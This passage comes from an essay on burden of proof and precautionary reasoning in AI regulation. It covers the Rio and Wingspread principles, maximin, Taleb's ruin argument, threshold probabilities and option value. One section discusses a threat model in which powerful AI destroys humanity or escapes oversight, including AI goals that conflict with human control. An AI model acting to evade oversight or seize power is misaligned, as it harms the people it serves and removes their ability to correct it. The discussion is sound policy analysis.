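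To apply the test here, we can ask an opponent of stricter AI rules whether looser ones would be better. Thierer would often prefer looser rules, so his position does not rest on attachment to the status quo, whatever faults it may have. He objects, for instance, to the Food and Drug Administration's order that the company 23andMe stop marketing its home genetic test.

Casado wants to keep the existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risks. His reason is that policymakers developed those rules over decades, as each generation of computers raised new concerns, and he thinks much of that work turned out well. This is reasonable to the extent that AI resembles earlier computers. If AI differs in ways that matter for safety, the rules' success with older machines is weaker evidence that they will suit AI.

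The test can also reveal inconsistency among supporters of restriction. Someone who would ban the new preservative but leave an old one on sale despite equally worrying evidence needs to explain the difference. Perhaps the old one would be expensive for bakers to replace, or decades of use have provided some reassurance. Without such a reason, they would be restricting the new product only because it is new.

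A presumption in favour of liberty is different from a preference for the familiar. If governments had required licences for powerful AI models for the past twenty years, and the evidence of danger were as uncertain as it is now, a consistent believer in the presumption of liberty would want to abolish the licences unless their defenders could justify them. Someone who would keep them without that justification is following Whately's presumption in favour of existing institutions. That presumption offers little support for permissionless innovation, because it also puts a burden of proof on the makers of new products.

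## The case for acting on serious risks before they are proved

Under Whately's presumption, the company would have to argue for its preservative merely because the preservative is new. The precautionary principle offers a better reason to demand an argument. A government that waits for proof of a serious harm may get that proof too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarizes the principle as "better safe than sorry". Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded a danger until science had confirmed it. But the slogan covers rules of very different strength, and an objection that defeats one of them may not apply to another.

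### From Rio to Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

This rule is weak because it excludes only one argument for delay. A government that follows it can still decline to ban the preservative because a ban would cost too much, or because the animal studies are poor. Anyone who wants certainty before every restriction has to reject Principle 15. Bommasani and colleagues, who want strong evidence only for highly committal policies, could accept it.

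The version agreed at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, is more demanding. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met there at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also says that the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The participants thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove afterwards what had hurt them.

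The two Wingspread demands are logically independent. A government could take precautions against the preservative while accepting that it must first show the suspicion to be reasonable. It could also put the burden on the company but set the standard low enough that two ordinary feeding studies would meet it. The Wingspread statement doesn't set a standard of proof. No product could meet a standard of certainty, but many could meet the "reasonable certainty" standard of American food law.

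### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts. If an activity could cause a certain kind of damage (the harm condition), and the evidence linking the activity to the damage is good enough (the knowledge condition), then decision-makers should take a certain step (the remedy). The last row of the table is an invented rule for the preservative.

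| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full certainty | Do not cite the uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, on precaution | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, without fully established cause and effect | Take precautionary measures |
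| Wingspread, on the burden | The same | The same | Make the proponent prove its case |
| A rule for the preservative | Serious liver disease | Two animal studies at realistic doses | Suspend sales until a longer study reports |

The preservative rule is easier to apply than the others because officials can check whether its conditions are met. It also shows that a precautionary rule still requires evidence. The toxicologists have to produce two studies, which is a much lighter burden of proof than showing that people will fall ill.

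### Choosing the option with the best worst case

One way to justify precaution is the *maximin* rule, under which the decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without having to estimate any probabilities. If the worst result of a ban is mouldy bread and the worst result of a licence is an epidemic of liver disease, maximin favours the ban.

Maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is absurd as a general rule for life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a good one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should take the dull job.

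Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances. He took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added a fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures.
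3. The other options have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The New Yorker's case doesn't meet the first two conditions, since she can look up the chance of a crash and cares a great deal about the better job. The preservative case may well meet all four. But if a famine threatened and the preservative would keep scarce food edible, the second condition would not be met, and banning the preservative would have an unacceptable outcome too.

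*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have found that core. It argues that a collection of different practices, like those people use in navigation, fits our intuitions better than one rule does, and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength. As the table shows, ranking is difficult because a rule that needs little evidence but imposes only a warning label isn't obviously stronger or weaker than one that needs good evidence but imposes a ban.

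Gardiner's first condition also makes the case for precaution depend on lacking reliable probabilities. If someone produced a well-founded probability of liver disease, the argument would no longer apply, even if that probability were alarming. The philosopher Lara Buchak avoids this problem in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) by basing worst-case reasoning on risk-avoidance, the view that worse scenarios deserve extra attention even when we know how likely they are.

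Buchak's wider theory of risk makes this precise. It values an option at its worst outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by a weight, which a cautious person may set below the improvement's probability. Suppose one option has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, while another is certain to be worth 85. The first option is worth 90 on average. If the weight is the square of the probability, it is worth only 81, and the cautious person takes the certain 85. Precaution can therefore vary in degree, but someone still has to defend the choice of weight to people who are less cautious.

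### When the precaution is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it forbids everything. Shutting nuclear power stations may lead to more coal smoke, and keeping a drug off the market may leave patients to die of a disease it could have treated. If any threat of harm triggers the principle, it prohibits using the technology, restricting it, and doing nothing. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

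This is a serious problem for the first Wingspread demand if it is taken literally. Mould on bread also threatens health, so the demand supports both banning the preservative and requiring it. The problem does not affect Principle 15, which does not require governments to act. The Wingspread participants also asked decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action, but gave no method for choosing among them.

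In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel requires a remedy to be proportionate, which involves two tests. Under the *consistency* test, a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the *efficiency* test, if several precautions pass, the government should prefer the one with the least harmful side effects. Suppose the rule is to prevent any serious disease for which there is a plausible biological mechanism. If some moulds produce toxins that damage the liver, a ban on the preservative fails the consistency test, because the same rule recommends against letting those moulds grow. The government could then try a different remedy, such as a ban combined with a shorter sell-by date, or raise the knowledge condition until only one of the two dangers meets it.

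Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restrictions on AI, though meant as a precaution, would increase existential risk. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) describes one way this could happen. After an accident, governments ban research on powerful AI and the funding disappears. Someone builds a powerful system anyway, largely by having AI improve itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. Under Steel's test, this scenario isn't enough to rule out a ban, but supporters of the ban must apply the same knowledge condition to it as to scenarios of AI catastrophe.

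### Irreversible, system-wide ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and four colleagues defended a much narrower principle in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. It applies only to *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity. They argue that nobody should take an action that risks ruin without near-certainty that it is safe, and that whoever proposes the action has the burden of proof. For local harms, they accept ordinary risk management.

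Their argument is about repetition. If an action has probability *p* of causing ruin, and people take *n* such actions, the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an action carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10 per cent after a hundred such actions and 63 per cent after a thousand. A gambler who loses everything can't recover it with later winnings, so a favourable average return doesn't protect someone who keeps playing. Similarly, a society that accepts every small risk of extinction in exchange for a benefit will eventually go extinct.

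The conclusion depends on the risk staying about the same from one action to the next. If the first action had a one-in-a-thousand risk and each later action were half as risky as the one before, the total risk could never exceed two in a thousand. People who expect society to learn from experience may think this is closer to the real pattern. The argument also doesn't identify which technologies threaten ruin. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in that class, and many biologists disagree. Read and Burnham report in *Risky Business* that when the Philippine Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle against such crops, scientists called the decision "anti-science". Read, a philosopher, is one of Taleb's co-authors.

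Repeated risks also create a problem for the precautionary principle. Suppose a government must take precautions once the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 per cent, and each new AI model adds a tenth of a per cent. No single release triggers the rule, but fifty releases together carry a risk of nearly 5 per cent. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the principle requires precautions if the whole series is considered but not if each decision is considered alone, and doesn't specify which to consider. She expects politicians to take the short-term view, as many have with climate change.

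Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosophers she was criticizing, agree with her about the politics. They reply that an ideal regulator would take into account that each year of development makes later restrictions harder, as AI becomes embedded in the economy. The accumulated risk would also cross the threshold at some point, even if nobody could say exactly when. But that assumes the regulator is adding up the risks from each year. The legislature can resolve this by setting a limit on the total risk, as it might for pollution in a river with many factories.

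### Bare possibilities and formal inconsistency

Manson raised a different objection, that the principle can justify anything if its knowledge condition requires only that harm be possible. For example, someone who would ban fossil fuels because they might cause a climate catastrophe would also have to oppose the ban, because it might conceivably wreck economies, destabilize governments and end in nuclear war.

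Defenders can answer this objection adequately by requiring more than a possibility. Gardiner asks for realistic outcomes, and Steel for a scientifically plausible mechanism. These requirements rule out the nuclear war story unless someone can support its steps. But they leave open what counts as realistic, which is what people dispute about human extinction from AI. The precautionary side can't settle that dispute by pointing to the size of the harm, because stories nobody believes can involve equally large harms.

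In a 2006 paper, Martin Peterson set out conditions that any rational decision rule should meet and proved that the precautionary principle cannot satisfy them all. Boyer-Kassem reviews the result in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). To illustrate the main idea, suppose the principle requires us always to prefer the option with the lower probability of catastrophe. Suppose also that a large enough benefit can exactly balance some tiny increase in that probability. We should then be indifferent between the two options, but the principle still requires us to prefer the safer one, so we have to give up either the principle or the assumption that benefits can offset such risks.

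Someone could hold that no benefit compensates for even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction, but they would then have to refuse a cure for cancer that raised the risk by one in a trillion. Most defenders would do better to give up the strict rule. Peterson's result matters less for a principle with thresholds, which excludes very small or poorly supported risks and doesn't rank every pair of options. It does not affect Principle 15, which bans the use of one bad argument and is not a decision rule.

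### Applying the principle to AI

Tokson uses the best-worst-case rule to argue for regulating AI now. In his view, precaution is justified when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify its costs and benefits well. Regulation that reduces the risk then has a better worst case than waiting. He supported California's SB 1047 as a small step of this kind. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI.

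Strictly applied, though, maximin doesn't support small steps. If human extinction remains possible after the bill passes, the worst case is the same with or without the bill, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Tokson's real reason for the bill is that it would make the catastrophe less likely, which is a claim about probability. He also thinks people can estimate that probability roughly, by multiplying the chances of building superhuman AI, of its goals diverging from ours, and of its then destroying us. He supports the last of these by pointing to the other species that humans have driven extinct. If such estimates are good enough to use, Gardiner's first condition isn't met, and Buchak's argument, which works with probabilities, would suit Tokson's case better.

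In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues from humility. Nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and before ChatGPT most researchers, including Bengio, thought such abilities were decades away. He therefore wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He also wants preparation to start early, because laws and treaties take years to put in place.

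Critics compare acting on unproved risks to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. Tokson cites a survey in which most experts gave 10 per cent or more. Bengio doesn't think policy should rest on such figures alone, but he regards them as an important signal.

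Humility is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it is less clear how much more it supports, since the cost of slowing AI down is uncertain too. Bengio argues that a breakthrough that doubled our life expectancy would not be worth much if we took "the risk of all dying" to get it sooner. But for someone with an incurable disease, finding the cure later means dying. Gardiner's second condition is hardest to meet here, because people care a great deal about what advanced AI might give them. Bengio's more modest conclusion, that governments should invest more in understanding and reducing the risks, doesn't depend on that condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it.

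### Must optimists explain how humanity survives?

Bengio asks those who aren't worried for evidence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, specify what the evidence would have to show. They start from a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy, over a period of a few thousand years. Humanity survives only if one of the steps fails, and the three philosophers describe four ways this could happen:

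- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Against this, they point to rapid progress and the money and talent behind it.
- Humanity bans the research. Every country would have to agree, though each would gain by continuing.
- Powerful systems have goals that leave us alone. But AI and humans may compete for resources, and humans will try to control AI.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable this oversight has to be.

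They claim that this puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who must say which story they believe and why. They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows four of their examples.

| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
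| Ban on research | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Harmless goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **65.6%** |

They find the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that powerful AI will never arrive must still be more than 75 per cent sure that humanity would survive it to keep the total risk below 5 per cent.

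The calculation can show a confident person what their view commits them to, but it does not shift the burden of proof. The chance of survival is one minus the chance of destruction, so anyone who lacks good grounds for one figure also lacks them for the other. Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, concludes that neither side may treat its own view as the default. He adds that the method tends to overestimate the danger, because it leaves out any way of surviving that nobody has thought of. For example, many powerful AI systems with different goals might keep one another in check. Arguments that start from particular disasters tend to underestimate the danger, because they leave out disasters nobody has imagined. Dung suggests using the first method for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound.

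Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people have experience with friends skipping parties but none with civilizations building superhuman AI.

Grossi shows how much the omissions could matter. He starts with the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent and adds four unlisted survival stories, each with a 50 per cent chance, which lowers the risk to 0.39 per cent. But the listed barriers may also depend on one another. If oversight would work mainly by using trustworthy AI to watch other AI, it is likely to fail when attempts to give AI harmless goals have failed. Allowing for such links, he gets 10.4 per cent. The last two results differ by a factor of about 27, although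 both come from assigning equal chances to possibilities he knows nothing about. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for a specific figure or even a range.

Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects to the inference that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would destroy us. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but we would want a concrete mechanism before concluding that they will wipe out humanity. A father wants some money and influence to look after his children, but he doesn't want unlimited amounts whatever the consequences. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their strength is roughly comparable, which may not hold between humans and a far more powerful AI. They also say that they aimed only to lower our confidence that AI won't have destructive goals, not to prove that it will. Svarc's objection therefore weakens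 the prediction of catastrophe much more than the claim that we can't rule it out. A precautionary rule that requires a credible threat needs something stronger than that claim but weaker than the prediction, and a concrete mechanism would help to meet the requirement.

### Biased evidence, and rules that produce better evidence

The survival argument uses reasoning in place of missing evidence. Casper and colleagues ask why the evidence is missing and argue that the existing evidence is biased in ways that make AI look safer than it is.

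Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a model not to make openly racist statements and test whether they have succeeded, but subtler prejudices remain. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests for harmless behaviour mostly measured how capable a model was. Harms without precedent have no record to study. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings. The evidence also depends on who produces it. Researchers come from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found an overwhelming emphasis on performance and little on users' rights or ethics. Most academic computer scientists in one study had worked for large technology companies or taken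 their money.

These biases make an absence of published harm weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A clean result from a test that is right 90 per cent of the time cut the preservative's chance of being harmful from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If the company publishes only a third of its bad results, the absence of a published bad result lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent. This does not show that AI is dangerous, and some of the biases could also work in the other direction, since a researcher who studies catastrophic risk has reasons to publish alarming results.

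Casper and colleagues want process rules, such as registration and incident reporting, before risks are proved. Their 15 proposals also include independent risk assessments, reports on how people use an AI model after release, and a record of any procedures for shutting it down. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the others' safety practices. Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration similarly calls for an environmental impact assessment before activities likely to do significant damage.

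Mistakes in these rules also do less harm than mistakes in a ban. Casper and colleagues would apply some of the rules only to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power, though they admit that both are poor measures of danger. If the threshold is wrong, a harmless model generates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban based on the same threshold would keep it off the market. They therefore think a ban would need a careful comparison of costs and benefits first.

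In terms of Manson's three parts, process rules are a mild remedy that a weak knowledge condition can justify. They require only a reason to investigate, which is much easier to give than a reason to prohibit. But they leave the default unchanged, so the company may go on selling its model while officials read the reports. That is reasonable when a government can stop the harm once the reports reveal it. If the harm is irreversible, as in the cases that concern Taleb and colleagues, the reports may come too late, and the government has to decide whether to keep the model off the market until the reports are finished.

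## The case for comparing the costs of both errors

People who hold the third position in this debate think that disputes over the burden of proof come down to comparing the harm a restriction would do with the danger it is meant to prevent. A government might reasonably keep an AI model off the market until officials have read the reports if the delay would do little harm and the danger is serious, but let sales go ahead if the delay would do great harm and the danger is remote. On this view, "the burden of proof is on you" is shorthand for a claim about how probable a danger must be to justify the harm done by a restriction.

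The legal economist Louis Kaplow defends a version of this view in a 2012 article, also called *Burden of Proof*, by comparing courts with hospitals. Doctors ask how likely a disease is, how much the treatment would help a sick patient, and how much it would harm a healthy one. They may give a cheap vitamin to people who will probably gain nothing from it, but they want to be almost certain before starting a dangerous cancer treatment. Nobody thinks that a surgeon should operate whenever a disease is more likely than not, or that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one healthy person. Kaplow argues that licensing and other decisions about future conduct have the same structure as these medical decisions.

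### The threshold probability

The comparison needs four figures:

- *p*, the probability that the technology is dangerous
- *L*, the loss if it is dangerous and nobody restricts it
- *r*, the share of that loss the restriction would prevent
- *C*, the cost of the restriction, including the benefits people give up

Without the restriction, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, society pays *C* whether or not the technology is dangerous, and still faces the part of the loss that the restriction can't prevent. Restricting is cheaper on average if

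*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The *threshold probability* is *C* / (*r* × *L*). Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion (*C*). If the technology is dangerous, it will do $1,000 billion of damage (*L*), and the restriction would prevent a fifth of this (*r*) because many people would find ways around it. The threshold is 10 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 5 per cent, so an 8 per cent chance of danger would justify the restriction even though the technology is probably harmless.

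The table shows how much the threshold depends on the other figures, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Case | *C* | *L* | *r* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5% |
| A more effective restriction | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2% |
| A more expensive restriction | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 50% |
| A smaller danger | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 50% |
| A very small danger | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | None: the restriction costs more than it could save |

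The threshold is 5 per cent whichever side has the burden of proof. Either the critics must show that the probability is higher, or the company must show that it is lower. The burden decides the outcome only if neither side can prove its case.

Someone who would accept this restriction only if the danger were more likely than not must think that it really costs $100 billion, or that it would prevent much less harm than assumed. They may have good reasons, since the hidden losses that Thierer describes belong in *C*, and anyone who values freedom for its own sake can add a figure for that too. If the lost freedom is valued at as much as $20 billion, the threshold rises to 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that a restriction can be illegitimate even if its benefits exceed its costs, and Hansson would object that the formula ignores who benefits and who bears the risk.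 The test can show that a restriction costs more than it is worth, but a government may still have other reasons to reject a restriction that passes.

According to a National Academies report, Talbot Page made the case for this approach to environmental risks in 1978. Page argued that balancing the social costs of wrongly clearing a substance against those of wrongly condemning one works better than trying to avoid only one of the errors. The National Academies point out that he treated substances as either carcinogenic or not, whereas real substances vary in potency and regulators can set an exposure limit at any level.

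When there are several restrictions to choose from, each step to a stricter one has its own threshold. Suppose a lighter rule would cost $2 billion and prevent 12 per cent of the loss, which gives it a threshold of about 1.7 per cent. Moving from that rule to the $10 billion restriction would cost another $8 billion and prevent another $80 billion of damage if the technology is dangerous, so the move is worth making only if the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. At 8 per cent, the stricter rule is better than no rule but worse than the lighter one. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that governments consider less restrictive measures first.

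### Legal standards as thresholds

The same reasoning can express legal standards of proof as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that a court that wants to minimize expected costs should convict only if the odds of guilt exceed the cost of convicting an innocent person divided by the cost of acquitting a guilty one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as people often assume in civil cases, the threshold is a probability of 50 per cent. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

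The policy formula can be written in the same way:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

In the example, a false alarm wastes $10 billion. A missed danger costs $190 billion, because the government could have spent $10 billion to prevent $200 billion of damage. The threshold is therefore 10/200, the same 5 per cent as before. Because the missed danger is 19 times as bad as the false alarm, the standard of proof should be far lower than in a criminal trial.

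The figure of ten comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi interpret such remarks as judges' estimates of how bad the two errors are. But Blackstone's words can also describe how many errors of each kind a court should make. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91 per cent threshold can produce any ratio of these errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart. For example, if 500 defendants are each 95 per cent likely to be guilty and another 500 are each 2 per cent likely, jurors using the 91 per cent threshold convict the first group, including about 25 innocent people, and acquit the second,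 including about 10 guilty ones.

A policy threshold doesn't determine the ratio of errors either. If a government restricts a hundred technologies that each have an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, about 92 of the restrictions will be false alarms. With the figures above, the hundred restrictions would cost $1,000 billion and prevent about $1,600 billion of damage, so a sensible threshold can produce a long series of false alarms.

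Kaplow rejects the common view that higher stakes call for stronger proof, because higher stakes also make it worse to let a guilty person go. If *C* and *L* both become ten times larger, the threshold stays at 5 per cent. By this reasoning, an "extraordinary" measure needs more evidence only if its cost is large compared with the harm it would prevent. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should want more assurance before licensing someone to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence, because an unsafe driver would do more damage.

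Kaplow sees a good argument for very demanding standards where governments may abuse their power. A ruler who can easily win prosecutions can use them against political opponents. Similarly, a government that can block any AI model on a 5 per cent suspicion might use that power to help friendly companies. In principle, officials could include the risk of abuse in *C*, but those most likely to abuse the power are the least likely to estimate that risk honestly. This is a reason for legislatures to fix a standard in advance, even if honest officials would decide more accurately by calculating case by case.

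### How much evidence is enough

So far we have taken the probability as given, but Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't provide it to the government without thinking about the consequences. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before testing the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

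Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take such risks throughout their work, using research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, as an example. Toxicologists give different doses to groups of rats and count the cancers. The level of statistical significance they choose determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats must be to count as real. A stricter level reduces false positives, which lead to too much regulation, but makes toxicologists more likely to miss a real effect, which leads to too little. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

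Even counting the cancers required judgement. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential study of female rats in 1978. A pathologist re-examined the same slides of liver tissue for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists settled their disagreements over some slides by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its rules after their review. Anyone classifying a doubtful growth could foresee which way a mistake would push the regulations. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have prevented this, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

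One objection is that scientists should report probabilities and let governments decide what to do about them. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct, and so must also judge whether the evidence is sufficient. That is true, but it doesn't show that the consequences of error must affect the report as much as they affect the policy. For example, a pathologist who reports 10 clear tumours and 6 doubtful ones leaves more of the decision to the government than one who reports 16 tumours.

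In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject the argument more completely. They point out that a significance test helps scientists decide whether an experiment found a real difference, while deciding that a chemical causes cancer takes several kinds of evidence, which researchers can assess by scientific standards. They fear that bringing social values into that assessment would encourage wishful thinking and make disagreements harder to resolve. They would weigh the costs of error when deciding how to act, but not when drawing scientific conclusions.

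A government shouldn't count the same caution twice. The National Academies describe analysts who prefer high estimates of risk because they think a false assurance of safety is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose a toxicologist's best estimate is 2 per cent, but she reports 6 per cent to be safe. A minister who then applies the 5 per cent threshold will impose the restriction. But the threshold is already low because missing a danger does so much harm, and at 2 per cent the restriction does more harm than good. The minister needs the toxicologist's best estimate and an account of how the scientists handled doubtful cases.

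### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A government can also wait and restrict the technology later if it receives a warning. Suppose the $10 billion restriction is the only one available and the probability of danger is 8 per cent. Never acting has an expected cost of 0.08 × $1,000 billion, or $80 billion. Acting now costs $10 billion for certain and leaves 80 per cent of the possible damage, for an expected cost of $10 billion + 0.08 × $800 billion, or $74 billion.

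Let *w* be the chance that a dangerous technology gives a clear warning in time. If the warning comes, the government pays $10 billion for the restriction and suffers $800 billion of damage, $810 billion in total. If it doesn't come, the damage is $1,000 billion. If the technology is harmless, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.08 × [810*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*)] = 0.08 × (1,000 − 190*w*)

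Waiting costs less than acting now only if *w*, the chance of a timely warning, is above about 39 per cent. At 60 per cent, waiting costs about $71 billion and is the best choice. At 20 per cent, it costs about $77 billion, which is less than never acting but more than acting now.

This calculation makes three assumptions that favour waiting: harmless technologies never cause false warnings, a late restriction works as well as an early one, and lifting an early restriction recovers none of its cost. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives the following results.

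| Assumption | Chance of a timely warning needed for waiting to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| As in the calculation | 39% |
| A harmless technology causes a false warning 20% of the time | 52% |
| An early restriction has a 50% chance of ending halfway, saving $5 billion, if the technology is harmless | 55% |
| A restriction after the warning prevents 10% of the loss instead of 20% | 83% |

The best choice also depends on the probability of danger. If danger is 20 per cent likely, then under the original assumptions waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of a timely warning is above 79 per cent. If danger is less than 5 per cent likely, acting now isn't justified, but waiting is still better than ruling out action if there is any chance of a useful warning.

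The calculation can also be used to value better evidence. If a study could establish with certainty whether the technology is dangerous before the decision was made, the expected cost would fall from $74 billion to $64.8 billion. The study would therefore be worth up to $9.2 billion, mostly because it would probably spare the government a needless restriction. Economists call this amount the *value of information*. A study that couldn't change the decision would have no value in this sense.

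Incident reporting can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose the rules that Casper and colleagues want would raise the chance of a timely warning from 30 to 60 per cent. The government's best choice would then change from acting now, at an expected cost of $74 billion, to waiting, at an expected cost of about $71 billion. The rules would be worth about $3 billion, even though they don't make the technology itself safer.

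### Choices that are hard to undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural areas, showed that an irreversible choice has a cost that a simple comparison of averages leaves out. Suppose a dam would bring a net benefit of $100 million if the valley it floods is ordinary, and a net loss of $80 million if the valley turns out to be precious. If both are equally likely, building the dam now is worth $10 million on average. Waiting a year would cost $5 million but reveal which kind of valley it is. The government could then build only if the valley is ordinary, and that plan is worth $45 million on average. The extra $35 million is the *option value* of waiting, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

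Comparing the costs of both errors supports early restriction when a decision to allow the technology can't be reversed. Once a company has let people download an AI model, it can't recall every copy, whereas a government that delays the release can still allow it later. A food preservative is easier to withdraw, although people who have already eaten it can't undo the exposure.

Restrictions can be irreversible too, since engineers design products to fit them and a laboratory that closes may permanently lose its staff. The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar point about pollution policy, noting that companies cannot recover money spent on pollution controls even if the pollution proves harmless. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which may be a short delay in one case and a limited release in another.

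The source of the information also matters. In the dam example, the government can learn about the valley without flooding it. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, as Wildavsky thought, a ban preserves the option to use it later but doesn't produce the information needed to decide whether to do so. A small trial may then be better than a ban or a full release, so long as the trial can't cause the irreversible harm.

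### Arguing about the prior instead

A critic may say that the formula only replaces the argument about who has the burden of proof with one about the *prior*, the probability people should start from before considering the new evidence. Suppose two experts agree on every cost, and agree that a test result is five times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is harmless. If one starts with a 1 per cent probability of danger and the other with 2 per cent, the result raises their estimates to 4.8 and 9.3 per cent. The first is just below the threshold and the second is well above it, so a difference of one percentage point between their priors decides the policy.

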